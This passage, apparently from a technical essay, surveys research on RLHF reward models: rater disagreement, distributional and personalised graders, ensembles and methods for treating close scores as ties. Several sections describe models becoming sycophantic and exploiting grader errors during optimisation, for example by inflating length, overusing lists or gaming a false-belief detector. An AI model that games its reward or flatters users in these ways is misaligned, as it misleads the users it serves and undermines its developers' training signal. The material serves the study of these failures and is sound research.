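| Different readings of an unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
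| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Ordinary graders treated pairs of replies that divided the raters much like pairs the raters agreed on. A grader trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two replies when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 when they were strongly divided. In MultiPref, a language model prompted to act as a judge picked a winner in 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed and 76.0% of pairs where they were strongly divided.

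The researchers searched WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge, for the 50 prompts most likely to divide people. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. A developer who chose a cautious policy would lose points on all 21, even though people disagree about what the model should do.

### Graders that predict disagreement

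Zhang and colleagues' alternative is a distributional grader, which predicts a range of opinions about each reply instead of a single score. In one version, the grader predicts a mean and a variance for each reply's score. If scores drawn from two replies' distributions differ by less than 0.5, the result counts as a tie. A difference between 0.5 and 1.5 counts as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted mix of answers is close to the mix that raters gave. The grader then flags a pair as divisive if the variances are large compared with the difference between the means.

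Each grader's score for spotting divisive pairs is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair above a randomly chosen one the raters agreed on. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Grader | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
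| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional graders had an AUROC about 0.16 higher than standard ones at identifying divisive pairs. If the divisive pairs are the 11% with strong preferences on both sides, the MultiPref test of 500 pairs had only about 55 of them, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. The gain is probably real, but an AUROC of 0.615 is still weak, because the distributional grader would rank an agreed pair as more divisive than a divided one 38.5% of the time.

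The new graders were no more accurate at predicting which reply a rater would prefer. That makes sense, because knowing that raters are divided doesn't tell you which reply the next rater will prefer. A developer could use a warning of disagreement to send divisive prompts to more raters or to have a model ask the user what they want.

### Two groups with opposite tastes

Suppose half of all raters like detailed replies and half like short ones, and each person picks their favourite kind 90% of the time. The detailed reply then wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of the votes, so a grader without the rater's group as an input can't exceed 50% accuracy. Adding that input raises the limit to 90%.

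Suppose raters form two equal groups with opposite preferences, and each rater gives their group's answer 90% of the time. Their anonymous votes split evenly, just as they would if everyone guessed. Asking the same people again would reveal the difference, because members of the two groups would repeat their answers 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and guessers only 50% of the time.

Rater IDs can also help distinguish differing tastes from guessing, provided raters judge several of the same pairs. Two raters with the same taste agree on 82% of these pairs, two with opposite tastes agree on 18%, and two guessers agree on 50%. Over ten shared pairs, two raters with the same taste would agree on five or fewer only about 2% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reports that preference datasets don't reliably include rater IDs, so developers can't always make this check.

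Stable groups of raters don't always reflect different tastes, either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both would answer consistently, so re-asking them wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding. Clearer instructions would fix it, whereas a personalised grader would just learn both readings.

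### What personalised graders need

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a grader trained on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on the pooled preferences gives everyone direct answers.

A personalised grader can learn a short list of numbers describing each user, combine a shared score with a personal one, or read the user's earlier choices along with the replies. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks, but these gains don't measure how well graders predict preferences.

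Personalisation may need little data from each user if a few known tastes explain most of the disagreement. In the two-group example, one answer identifies a user's group 90% of the time, so a grader can predict the next answer with 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% accuracy. After three answers, accuracy rises to 87.8%, close to the ceiling of 90%.

Learning each person's preferences from scratch would take far more votes than placing them in a known group. The arena data used to test am-ELO had only about 2.5 conversations per IP address. That might be enough to place a user in a group, if the user happened to judge the right pairs, but not to train a separate grader for each user. Finding the groups in the first place also takes raters who each judge many pairs.

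How much personalisation can help depends on why raters disagree. If the 20 evenly split pairs in the hundred-pair example reflect two tastes, as above, knowing the user's group raises the ceiling from 78% to 86%, but if raters are guessing on those pairs, the ceiling stays at 78%. A developer can check which is true before building anything by asking a few hundred raters the same questions again. The case for personalisation is strongest for products with returning users and weakest for anonymous visitors who make only one comparison.

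Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation can trap users in filter bubbles or make them easier to manipulate, and proposes fixed safety limits for all users. Personalisation also doesn't correct mistaken beliefs. A grader tailored to someone who thinks the ball costs ten cents would learn to prefer that answer.

### Errors that more labels reinforce

When more than half of raters are wrong, collecting more labels makes the majority vote less reliable. In the bat-and-ball example, seven in ten raters choose the wrong answer. A single label is right 30% of the time, a majority vote of three raters 22%, and a majority vote of 25 only 2%. A grader trained on many such questions would learn to prefer the intuitive mistake.

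Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they're wrong, may spread from raters to a grader. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a grader with unlimited labels and no limits on what it can learn. For prompts that state a false belief, the paper compares replies that agree with the user to replies that correct the user. If raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the grader gives agreeing replies a higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of raters preferring them are positive.

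A grader can give correcting replies a higher average score than agreeing ones even when raters share a mild bias toward agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where they notice a glaring mistake. The log-odds of preferring the agreeing reply are 0.20 in each of the first nine and −2.94 in the tenth. The average is −0.11, which favors the correcting replies.

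Shapira and colleagues then tested public graders on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

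The graders therefore favoured correction on most questions, whereas a grader with no preference would have favoured agreement on about half. The experiment also doesn't show that raters caused the errors, since a grader may score a false reply highly because it lacks the relevant facts. Still, averages over all questions would hide the 30% to 40% on which optimizing against the grader makes a model more sycophantic.

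Raters may favor a reply because it is supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as on public arenas. If so, having someone else judge the replies would reduce the bias, but collecting more votes from the original users would not. They also propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of replies that agree with a false belief. This requires a separate way to detect false beliefs and agreement with them, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

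Limited attention can cause a shared bias even when raters know what they want. Xing models the log-odds of a choice as

default + attention × true difference in quality.

The default covers anything that sways raters without careful reading, such as length, polish or position on the screen. Suppose reply A is much better than reply B, by 4 on the log-odds scale, because B contains a serious error deep in the text. If attention is 0.05 and the default is zero, the log-odds for A are only 0.2, and 55% of raters choose it. Raters paying full attention could split the same way over two replies of nearly equal quality.

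More labels would measure the 55% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is correct. If B also looks more polished, and raters' default preference for polish is worth 0.5 in log-odds, the log-odds for A become 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and only 43% of raters choose the better reply. Once most raters choose the worse reply for its polish, more labels train the grader to prefer polish over accuracy.

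Uneven attention can also make Bradley-Terry misrank replies, as in the joke example, even when every majority is right. In one of Xing's examples, about 60% of raters prefer the best reply, A, to each of B and C, but 88% prefer B to C because the difference is easy to see. Bradley-Terry therefore ranks B first.

When raters miss something, helping them see it is better than hiring more raters. With full attention, a single label would identify the better reply in the example about 98% of the time. With an attention of 0.05 and no default, Xing's bound requires at least 82 labels for 95% reliability. Highlighting factual claims or giving raters a fact-checking tool could be cheaper than collecting that many labels. Response times might also help find hidden differences. In a dataset of visual judgements, Xing found that they carried information about the size of a difference that single choices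 lacked.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Another approach is to remove raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They called a rater inconsistent on two similar prompts if the rater's scores for them differed by at least 15 points. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

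Some raters contradicted themselves sharply. One gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In PRISM, another dataset, someone rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the exchange gave the rater no real basis for a preference in 57% of these cases, and that the rater had weighed legitimate considerations differently each time in 32%.

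If raters without a preference answer at random, a grader can average out their answers, but it needs more labels to do so. When a third of labels are guesses, the signal shrinks to two-thirds, and training takes 2.25 times as many labels as it would without guesses. If a developer could identify and drop every guess, training would take only 1.5 times as many. Errors caused by wording are harder to average away, because a technical phrasing may make the same request seem less alarming to most raters.

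The less consistent half of raters in PluriHarms also gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so their inconsistency wasn't just random noise around a shared opinion. The paper's abstract describes a shift of this size as the effect of filtering, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only 6.6 points.

Consistency and high ratings could be linked without any difference in care, because someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to vary and will look consistent. Removing the same number of raters at random would also change some close verdicts, so inconsistency may account for less than the full 18.6%. The raters scored single prompts, so the figure doesn't measure how often filtering would reverse a preference between two replies.

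Filtering out inconsistent raters would also remove a careful rater who changes their mind on close calls, and it would keep one who always gives the same wrong answer, such as ten cents in the bat-and-ball problem. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better graders. A fair test would train graders with and without the inconsistent raters and compare the graders on questions with checkable answers, because scoring them against the remaining raters would favour the grader trained only on those raters.

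## Ensemble disagreement as a sign of grader error

Finding a grader's errors usually takes more human answers, or someone who can work out the truth. An easier check is to train several graders for the same task and look for pairs on which their predictions differ. If five graders give one pair five very different probabilities, most of them must be wrong. If all five agree, they may all be right or may all have learned the same mistake, so the check works only to the extent that their errors are independent.

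An ensemble is a set of graders, called members, trained for the same task. The easiest way to make members differ is to change the random seed. Each member then starts from the same pretrained language model but has a different randomly initialized final layer and trains on the comparisons in a different order. A developer can also resample the data so that each member trains on a different selection of comparisons. Pretraining a separate language model for each member takes the most compute, but it makes the members differ even before training on the comparisons.

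### What disagreement measures

A prediction's uncertainty can be expressed in bits using the entropy formula

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which gives 1 for an even split and 0 for certainty. If p̄ is the average of the members' probabilities, H(p̄) is the ensemble's total uncertainty about the next rater's answer. The average of the members' own entropies is never larger than this, and the difference is their disagreement:

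total uncertainty = average member uncertainty + disagreement.

The average uncertainty of an ensemble's members is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in raters' answers that more data can't remove. Disagreement between the members is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the graders haven't learned yet. Three ensembles, each with five graders, show how well this works.

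| Members' probabilities | Average | Total (bits) | Average member uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Three at 0.95, two at 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Five at 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

The totals in the top two rows are almost equal, but for different reasons. Five members at 0.55 all predict a nearly even split among raters. In the mixed ensemble, every member makes a confident prediction and at least two are badly wrong, so more training data should help.

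Suppose raters are evenly split on the pair in the bottom row. The true uncertainty is then 1 bit, and all five members are overconfident, but their disagreement is zero. The top row could also be misleading. Perhaps 95% of raters prefer one output for a reason that none of the members can detect, and 0.55 is the best guess any of them can make.

Disagreement can therefore be a sign that the members lack knowledge, but it doesn't measure the ceiling that rater noise sets. If five members predicted p perfectly in the hundred-pair example, they would never disagree, but their choices would still fail to match a rater's on 22 pairs. Five members trained on very little data might disagree even about the 40 clearest pairs. More data would reduce their disagreement, but the ceiling would stay at 78%. The members' average uncertainty is more relevant to the ceiling, but only if they are calibrated,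 and a grader's confidence still gives only a lower bound on the ceiling.

Measuring disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities shows what it contributes to accuracy. For any true preference probability p,

(p̄ − p)² = average of (pᵢ − p)² − variance of the pᵢ.

Averaging the members' predictions reduces squared error by exactly their variance. If p is 0.95 for the mixed ensemble, the members' average squared error is 0.324, the variance is 0.194, and the ensemble's squared error is 0.130. When all five members predict 0.97 on an evenly split pair, the variance is zero, so the squared error stays at 0.221 after averaging.

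### How many independent members an ensemble is worth

Suppose each of n members makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The sum of the errors has n variance terms of σ² and n(n − 1) covariance terms of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of k independent members would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent members,

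k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.8, five members count as 5/4.2 = 1.2.

| Error correlation (r) | 5 members | 32 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With many members, the effective number approaches 1/r. Making members less alike soon matters more than adding them.

Correlation also makes errors harder for the developer to detect. On average, the variance between members is σ²(1 − r), because shared error moves all the members together. With r = 0.8, the disagreement reflects only a fifth of the error variance, and a developer who took the spread between members as their typical error would underestimate it by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The developer can't estimate r from the members' predictions alone, and also needs pairs that have a known right answer or many ratings.

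### An early test on summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among ensemble members could reveal a grader's errors. They trained small language models, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 92,858 of OpenAI's summary comparisons. Every member started as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new random final layer, and training adjusted the whole network. For each member, each comparison was either dropped or given double weight, with equal probability, so each member learned from about half the data.

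The graders were well calibrated overall, and calibration improved with model size and more data. Zhang and colleagues found that a later grader was overconfident, but they looked separately at pairs that raters had called ties. A grader can be well calibrated over a whole test and still be overconfident on a small part of it, so the two results don't conflict.

The researchers then tried active learning, which uses the grader's predictions to choose the comparisons people label. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and used the label of the one that a selection rule ranked most informative, until they had 4,096 labels. One rule picked the comparison that the grader rated closest to even. Another picked the one with the largest variance between ensemble members. A third picked a member at random and took the comparison that this member scored highest. Over five training runs, none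 of the rules did significantly better than picking at random.

Gleave and Irving suggest that the closest-to-even rule failed because it favours pairs on which raters are split. Labels for those pairs are noisy, so a grader learns little from them. Choosing by variance between ensemble members should have avoided this problem, because members can agree that a pair is even. Gleave and Irving also note that they could choose only among existing pairs, and that writing new pairs to resolve specific doubts might help more.

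To find out whether the disagreement itself was at fault, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they knew the true probabilities. They trained a grader on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and drew artificial labels from them. They then trained an ensemble on part of this artificial data. For every pair, they compared the variance between its members' predictions with the distance between the ensemble's prediction and the true probability.

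The rank correlation between ensemble variance and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value the researchers found. Disagreement therefore accounted for at most 13% of the variation in error (0.36 squared). Resampling the data seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that active learning failed largely because the uncertainty estimates were poor, and suspected that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model were too similar.

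A correlation of 0.36 is weak, but even a perfect measure of uncertainty would have a correlation well below 1, because it gives only the likely size of an error, and the actual error on a pair may be small. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1 on half the pairs and 3 on the other half, and an ensemble estimates these values exactly. An error from the uncertain half is larger than one from the other half only 80% of the time, and the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and the size of the actual error is 0.51. The highest correlation possible in the experiment depends on how much true uncertainty varied between pairs, which is unknown.

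Ensembles of thousands of members may not be good enough, although Gleave and Irving extrapolated that they might be. If predictions are roughly normal, a variance estimated from three members has a relative standard error of 100%, and one estimated from 42 members has a relative standard error of 22%. The rise from 0.25 to 0.36 may mostly reflect this more precise measurement, in which case adding more members would bring little further improvement. It also would not reveal errors that all members share.

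The artificial truth also came from a grader trained on human answers. Any bias this grader had learned from the raters counted as correct, so the experiment couldn't test whether disagreement exposes shared bias.

### Ten graders trained the same way

Graders trained on identical data can still give quite different scores. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) independently trained ten graders with the same data and settings. The graders' scores on a benchmark of accepted and rejected replies ranged from 1 to 20.

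| Type of pair | Mean variance of the accepted reply's score | Mean variance of the gap between the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 points on a 20-point scale. Much of this spread is harmless because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the gap between two scores, so graders' scores can differ in overall level and still imply the same preference. On reasoning pairs, the gap was nearly the same across graders.

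The score gap varied less across graders on hard chat pairs than on ordinary ones, although one would expect it to vary more if disagreement simply rose with difficulty. Differences in scale may explain this. If one grader's gaps are all 20% larger than another's, the two differ most on the pairs with the largest gaps, which are often the easiest. On hard pairs all the gaps could be small, so the variance could be low even if the graders choose different replies. Before using the variance as a warning of grader error, one would need to compare it with the size of the gap or convert the scores to probabilities.

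### How many votes 32 judges are worth

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 language models on three tasks about how sentences relate to each other, such as whether one follows from another. Each task had 1,000 items, and each item had labels from 100 people. The tasks involve judgements about meaning rather than preferences between outputs, but having so many human labels makes the models' errors unusually easy to measure.

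When Li and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the most common human label, the 32 judges were equivalent to only 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 independent votes on the three tasks. By the formula above, an effective size of 2 corresponds to an error correlation of (32/2 − 1)/31 = 0.48. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent votes.

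Judges' errors can be correlated even if the judges aren't very similar. Suppose each judge is wrong 5% of the time on half the items and 50% of the time on the rest, and the judges err independently on any given item. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.25 across the whole test, because they all do badly on the same items. By the formula, 32 such judges are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones. This probably explains some of the correlation in the study, since items that divide people are likely to be hard for every model.

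The researchers also measured how closely the distribution of the panel's answers matched that of human answers. They compared the share of judges who chose each label with the share of people who did, then worked out how many randomly chosen people would have come equally close. The results were 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4. The researchers estimated that an unlimited number of similar judges would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

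This measure can make a panel look worse than it is at predicting what most people prefer. Suppose people's answers split 60%, 30% and 10% among three labels, and all 32 judges choose the most common one. The panel's squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The expected squared error of one randomly chosen person's label is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. The panel therefore counts as 0.54/0.26 ≈ 2.1 people, even though every judge gave the answer that maximises accuracy.

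More varied errors don't always make a panel better. In an example by Li and colleagues, a measure of variety among four judges rises by 14% while the panel's squared error rises by 25%. Choosing members well can still help. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two, usually strong models that made similar errors. This raised their measure of variety by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose the panels and measured accuracy on the same items, so these small gains might not hold on new ones.

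Disagreement is more useful when a developer can compare it with known answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) used pairs with correct labels to learn how much weight to give each judge and how to turn the combined vote into a probability. On four benchmarks, using every judge gave better probabilities than using only the five most accurate. The weaker judges' dissent helped identify difficult items. A judge who is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, because the method can reverse the weaker judge's votes.

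On RewardBench 2, the log loss was 0.006 with all 174 graders and 0.013 with the best five. A log loss of 0.006 corresponds to a typical probability of 99.4% for the correct answer, so there was little uncertainty left to measure. The result may not hold for contested pairs, which have no answer key. The supporting theory also assumes that judges err independently given the correct answer, which the 32-judge results make doubtful.

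### Optimising against several graders

Errors in a grader matter more when a developer selects outputs by their scores, because selection favours outputs that the grader overrates. Suppose 12,500 outputs are equally good and a grader's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring output will be overrated by an average of about 3.9 points. Averaging the scores of five ensemble members reduces this overrating to about 1.7 points if their errors are independent, but only to about 3.6 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

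*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining members' scores: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting from the mean a penalty proportional to the variance between members. The table applies these rules to three made-up outputs, with a penalty of half the variance.

| Output | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
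|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 6.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| C | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

B has a higher mean score than A because one member scored B very high, and both cautious rules correct this. But they also rank C below A because one member gave C a zero, although the other four scored C much higher than A. If the zero is the mistake, a developer using either rule would miss the best output.

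Taking the minimum also causes a problem if the members' scores have different overall levels. If one member scored every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others did, it would always supply the minimum, and the other members would have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

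Coste and colleagues trained five small graders on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. The labels came from a much larger grader, which also served as the true measure of quality. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement among raters.

The best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 replies to each prompt. All three rules beat the average result from a single grader, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70% as the largest gain). With noisy labels, picking the reply with the highest mean score from more and more candidates eventually lowered the true quality. Selecting by the minimum or with the variance penalty prevented this. The percentages deserve little weight because a grader's scores have no natural zero, so a percentage gain depends on where the scale starts.

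When the researchers trained a language model on the scores instead, the cautious rules reduced the decline in quality but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it. With a single grader, preventing the decline required a penalty 20 times larger, and the trained model was noticeably worse. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean score but only about 20% when the variance was penalized, so the model was exploiting individual members' errors without the variance penalty.

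Ensembles of four or five members performed about equally well, and better than ensembles of three. The effective-size formula predicts this when errors are strongly correlated. The experiment favoured ensembles in one respect, because the flipped labels were random, and averaging across seeds wouldn't remove a bias that raters share.

A variance penalty's weight is also hard to transfer between graders. Doubling all scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the same weight makes the penalty twice as strong relative to the scores. Banerjee and colleagues tested a weight of 0.1 on a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model ended up worse than it started in 27% to 62% of cases, depending on how far training could move it, compared with 28% to 64% without the penalty. A different weight might have worked better.

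One proposed method divides by the variance between ensemble members instead of subtracting it. It first subtracts a weighted average of the scores for a prompt, so that an output counts as above or below average, and then divides by the variance. Uncertain scores then have little influence in either direction, whereas a subtracted penalty pushes the model away from uncertain outputs, including good ones. The chance that training made the model worse fell to between 5% and 7%. The improvement was modest on a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters. At the loosest limit the chance fell from 38% to 25%, and at the tightest limits the methods were about equal. These figures count only how often training does harm, not how much it improves the model, and they again rely on another grader in place of human judgement.

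### Errors that survive separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that a shared pretrained model was making ensemble members too similar. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model read. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 graders for each task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

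Graders with similar test accuracy can still choose different outputs. The graders were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two graders with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time.

The researchers measured how often best-of-N selection produced a better summary than the original model, as judged by a still larger grader. It did so 85.3% of the time with a single grader, 87.3% with five graders fine-tuned separately and 90.0% with five pretrained separately. Compared with a single grader, separate fine-tuning removed about 14% of failures and separate pretraining about 32%.

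The larger grader was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members and might share their errors, so the researchers also used a language model that had not seen this data as a judge. Its judgments also favoured separate pretraining for summaries, but for chat replies they showed no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble. In reinforcement learning, its judgments showed further training reducing quality in more cases than the larger grader's scores did. Any experiment that uses one grader to check others trained on the same data may therefore miss errors they share.

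Some errors survived even when every ensemble member was pretrained separately. After training for helpfulness, about half of the replies were in list format, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data, where preferred and rejected replies used lists equally often. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

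Disagreement among the five ensemble members did not reveal these errors, because all five rewarded the same habits. In the summary data, raters had preferred slightly longer texts, and each grader learned that preference and extended it to lengths far beyond any the raters had seen. Optimisation pushes outputs far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles underestimate uncertainty in that region, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, although they can estimate it reasonably well near the boundary between preferred and rejected examples.

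Simple measurements of the outputs can catch errors that the ensemble misses. The researchers found these patterns by tracking length, copying and formatting during training and comparing them with the preference data. Such checks work only for features that someone thinks to measure, but they work even when the ensemble members share the same errors.

### Cheaper substitutes

Running five graders takes five times as much computation as running one, and pretraining each separately takes far more. Several methods reduce the computation by sharing most of the network. With low-rank adaptation, the graders share pretrained weights and each learns only a small set of adjustments. Gleave and Irving suggested training only the bias terms, a small fraction of a network's parameters, or training a second network that generates ensemble members on demand. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single grader,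 which scores the same output repeatedly with a different random part of the network switched off each time. The variation in its scores serves as a measure of uncertainty.

All of these methods save money by using a single pretrained model, but they lose the variety that comes from using different ones, which helped most in the comparison by Eisenstein and colleagues. Those researchers also warn that dropout may underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, for the same reason as ordinary ensembles. Weight averaging, another substitute, merges several fine-tuned graders into one. The merged grader may be more robust than any of the originals and costs no more to run, but it gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to inspect.

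A developer who has only one pretrained model can reasonably use the methods that need little compute to reduce random error, but they are poorly suited to finding errors that come from the pretrained model or the raters.

### Treating close scores as ties

A developer can also use a grader's uncertainty to decide which differences in score to ignore. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) that graders nearly always give two outputs different scores, even when the outputs are equally good. If a prompt asks for a 2019 Wimbledon champion, the women's singles champion and a men's doubles champion are both correct answers. A grader might still score one slightly higher because of its style, and a model trained on the scores would learn to prefer that style.

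Standard accuracy tests don't measure whether a grader can identify equally good outputs, because one output in each pair is always supposed to be better. Viswanathan and colleagues propose reporting both how often the grader ranks a better output above a worse one and how often it rates equally good outputs as equal.

One method uses Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the probability that two outputs' scores differ by less than a set amount. It then groups the outputs so that any two in a group probably have scores that close, and replaces the scores with the ranks of the groups. For example, scores of 7.1, 6.9, 6.8, 4.2, 4.0 and 1.5 might become 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The grader needs no further training.

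A simple model from the paper shows why grouping scores can work better than ignoring small gaps. Suppose quality comes in levels one point apart, and each score has a random error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The grader always ranks outputs from different levels correctly but almost never gives two equally good outputs the same score. If the developer treats gaps smaller than ε as ties, two equally good outputs are tied with probability ε(2 − ε), and outputs from neighbouring levels are still ranked correctly with probability 1 − ε²/2. The average of these probabilities is highest at ε = 2/3, where they are 89% and 78%. Grouping scores with thresholds halfway between the levels gets both kinds of pair right every time.

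That perfect result requires knowing where the levels are and errors never larger than half the distance between them. In practice, the method has to estimate the groups from the scores. On a set of questions with several correct answers, the researchers report that it consistently improved the recognition of equally good outputs but was somewhat worse at separating good outputs from bad ones. They also trained language models on the original and grouped scores and tested them on mathematics and following instructions. Grouping was never significantly worse and was often much better. In a simulation that mixed a reward for following instructions with an irrelevant reward for style, grouping kept the model from improving on style while getting worse at following instructions.

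Grouping discards real information as well as noise. In the hundred-pair example, a grader that declared ties on the 20 evenly split pairs and then guessed would lose no accuracy. If it also declared ties on the 40 pairs with p = 0.75, its best possible accuracy would fall from 78% to 68%. Ranks also don't show how far apart the groups are, so a small improvement and a large one can earn the same reward.

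Outputs can't always be grouped in a way that matches their ties. Suppose three outputs score 1, 2 and 3, and the grader can distinguish two outputs only if their scores differ by more than 1.5. The output scoring 2 is then tied with both of the others, but they are not tied with each other. Any grouping has to separate two tied outputs or combine two that are not tied.

The method is also limited by the uncertainty estimate it uses. If a grader strongly prefers long answers in every dropout run, the method puts long and short answers of equal quality in different groups, and a model trained on the ranks still learns to write long answers.
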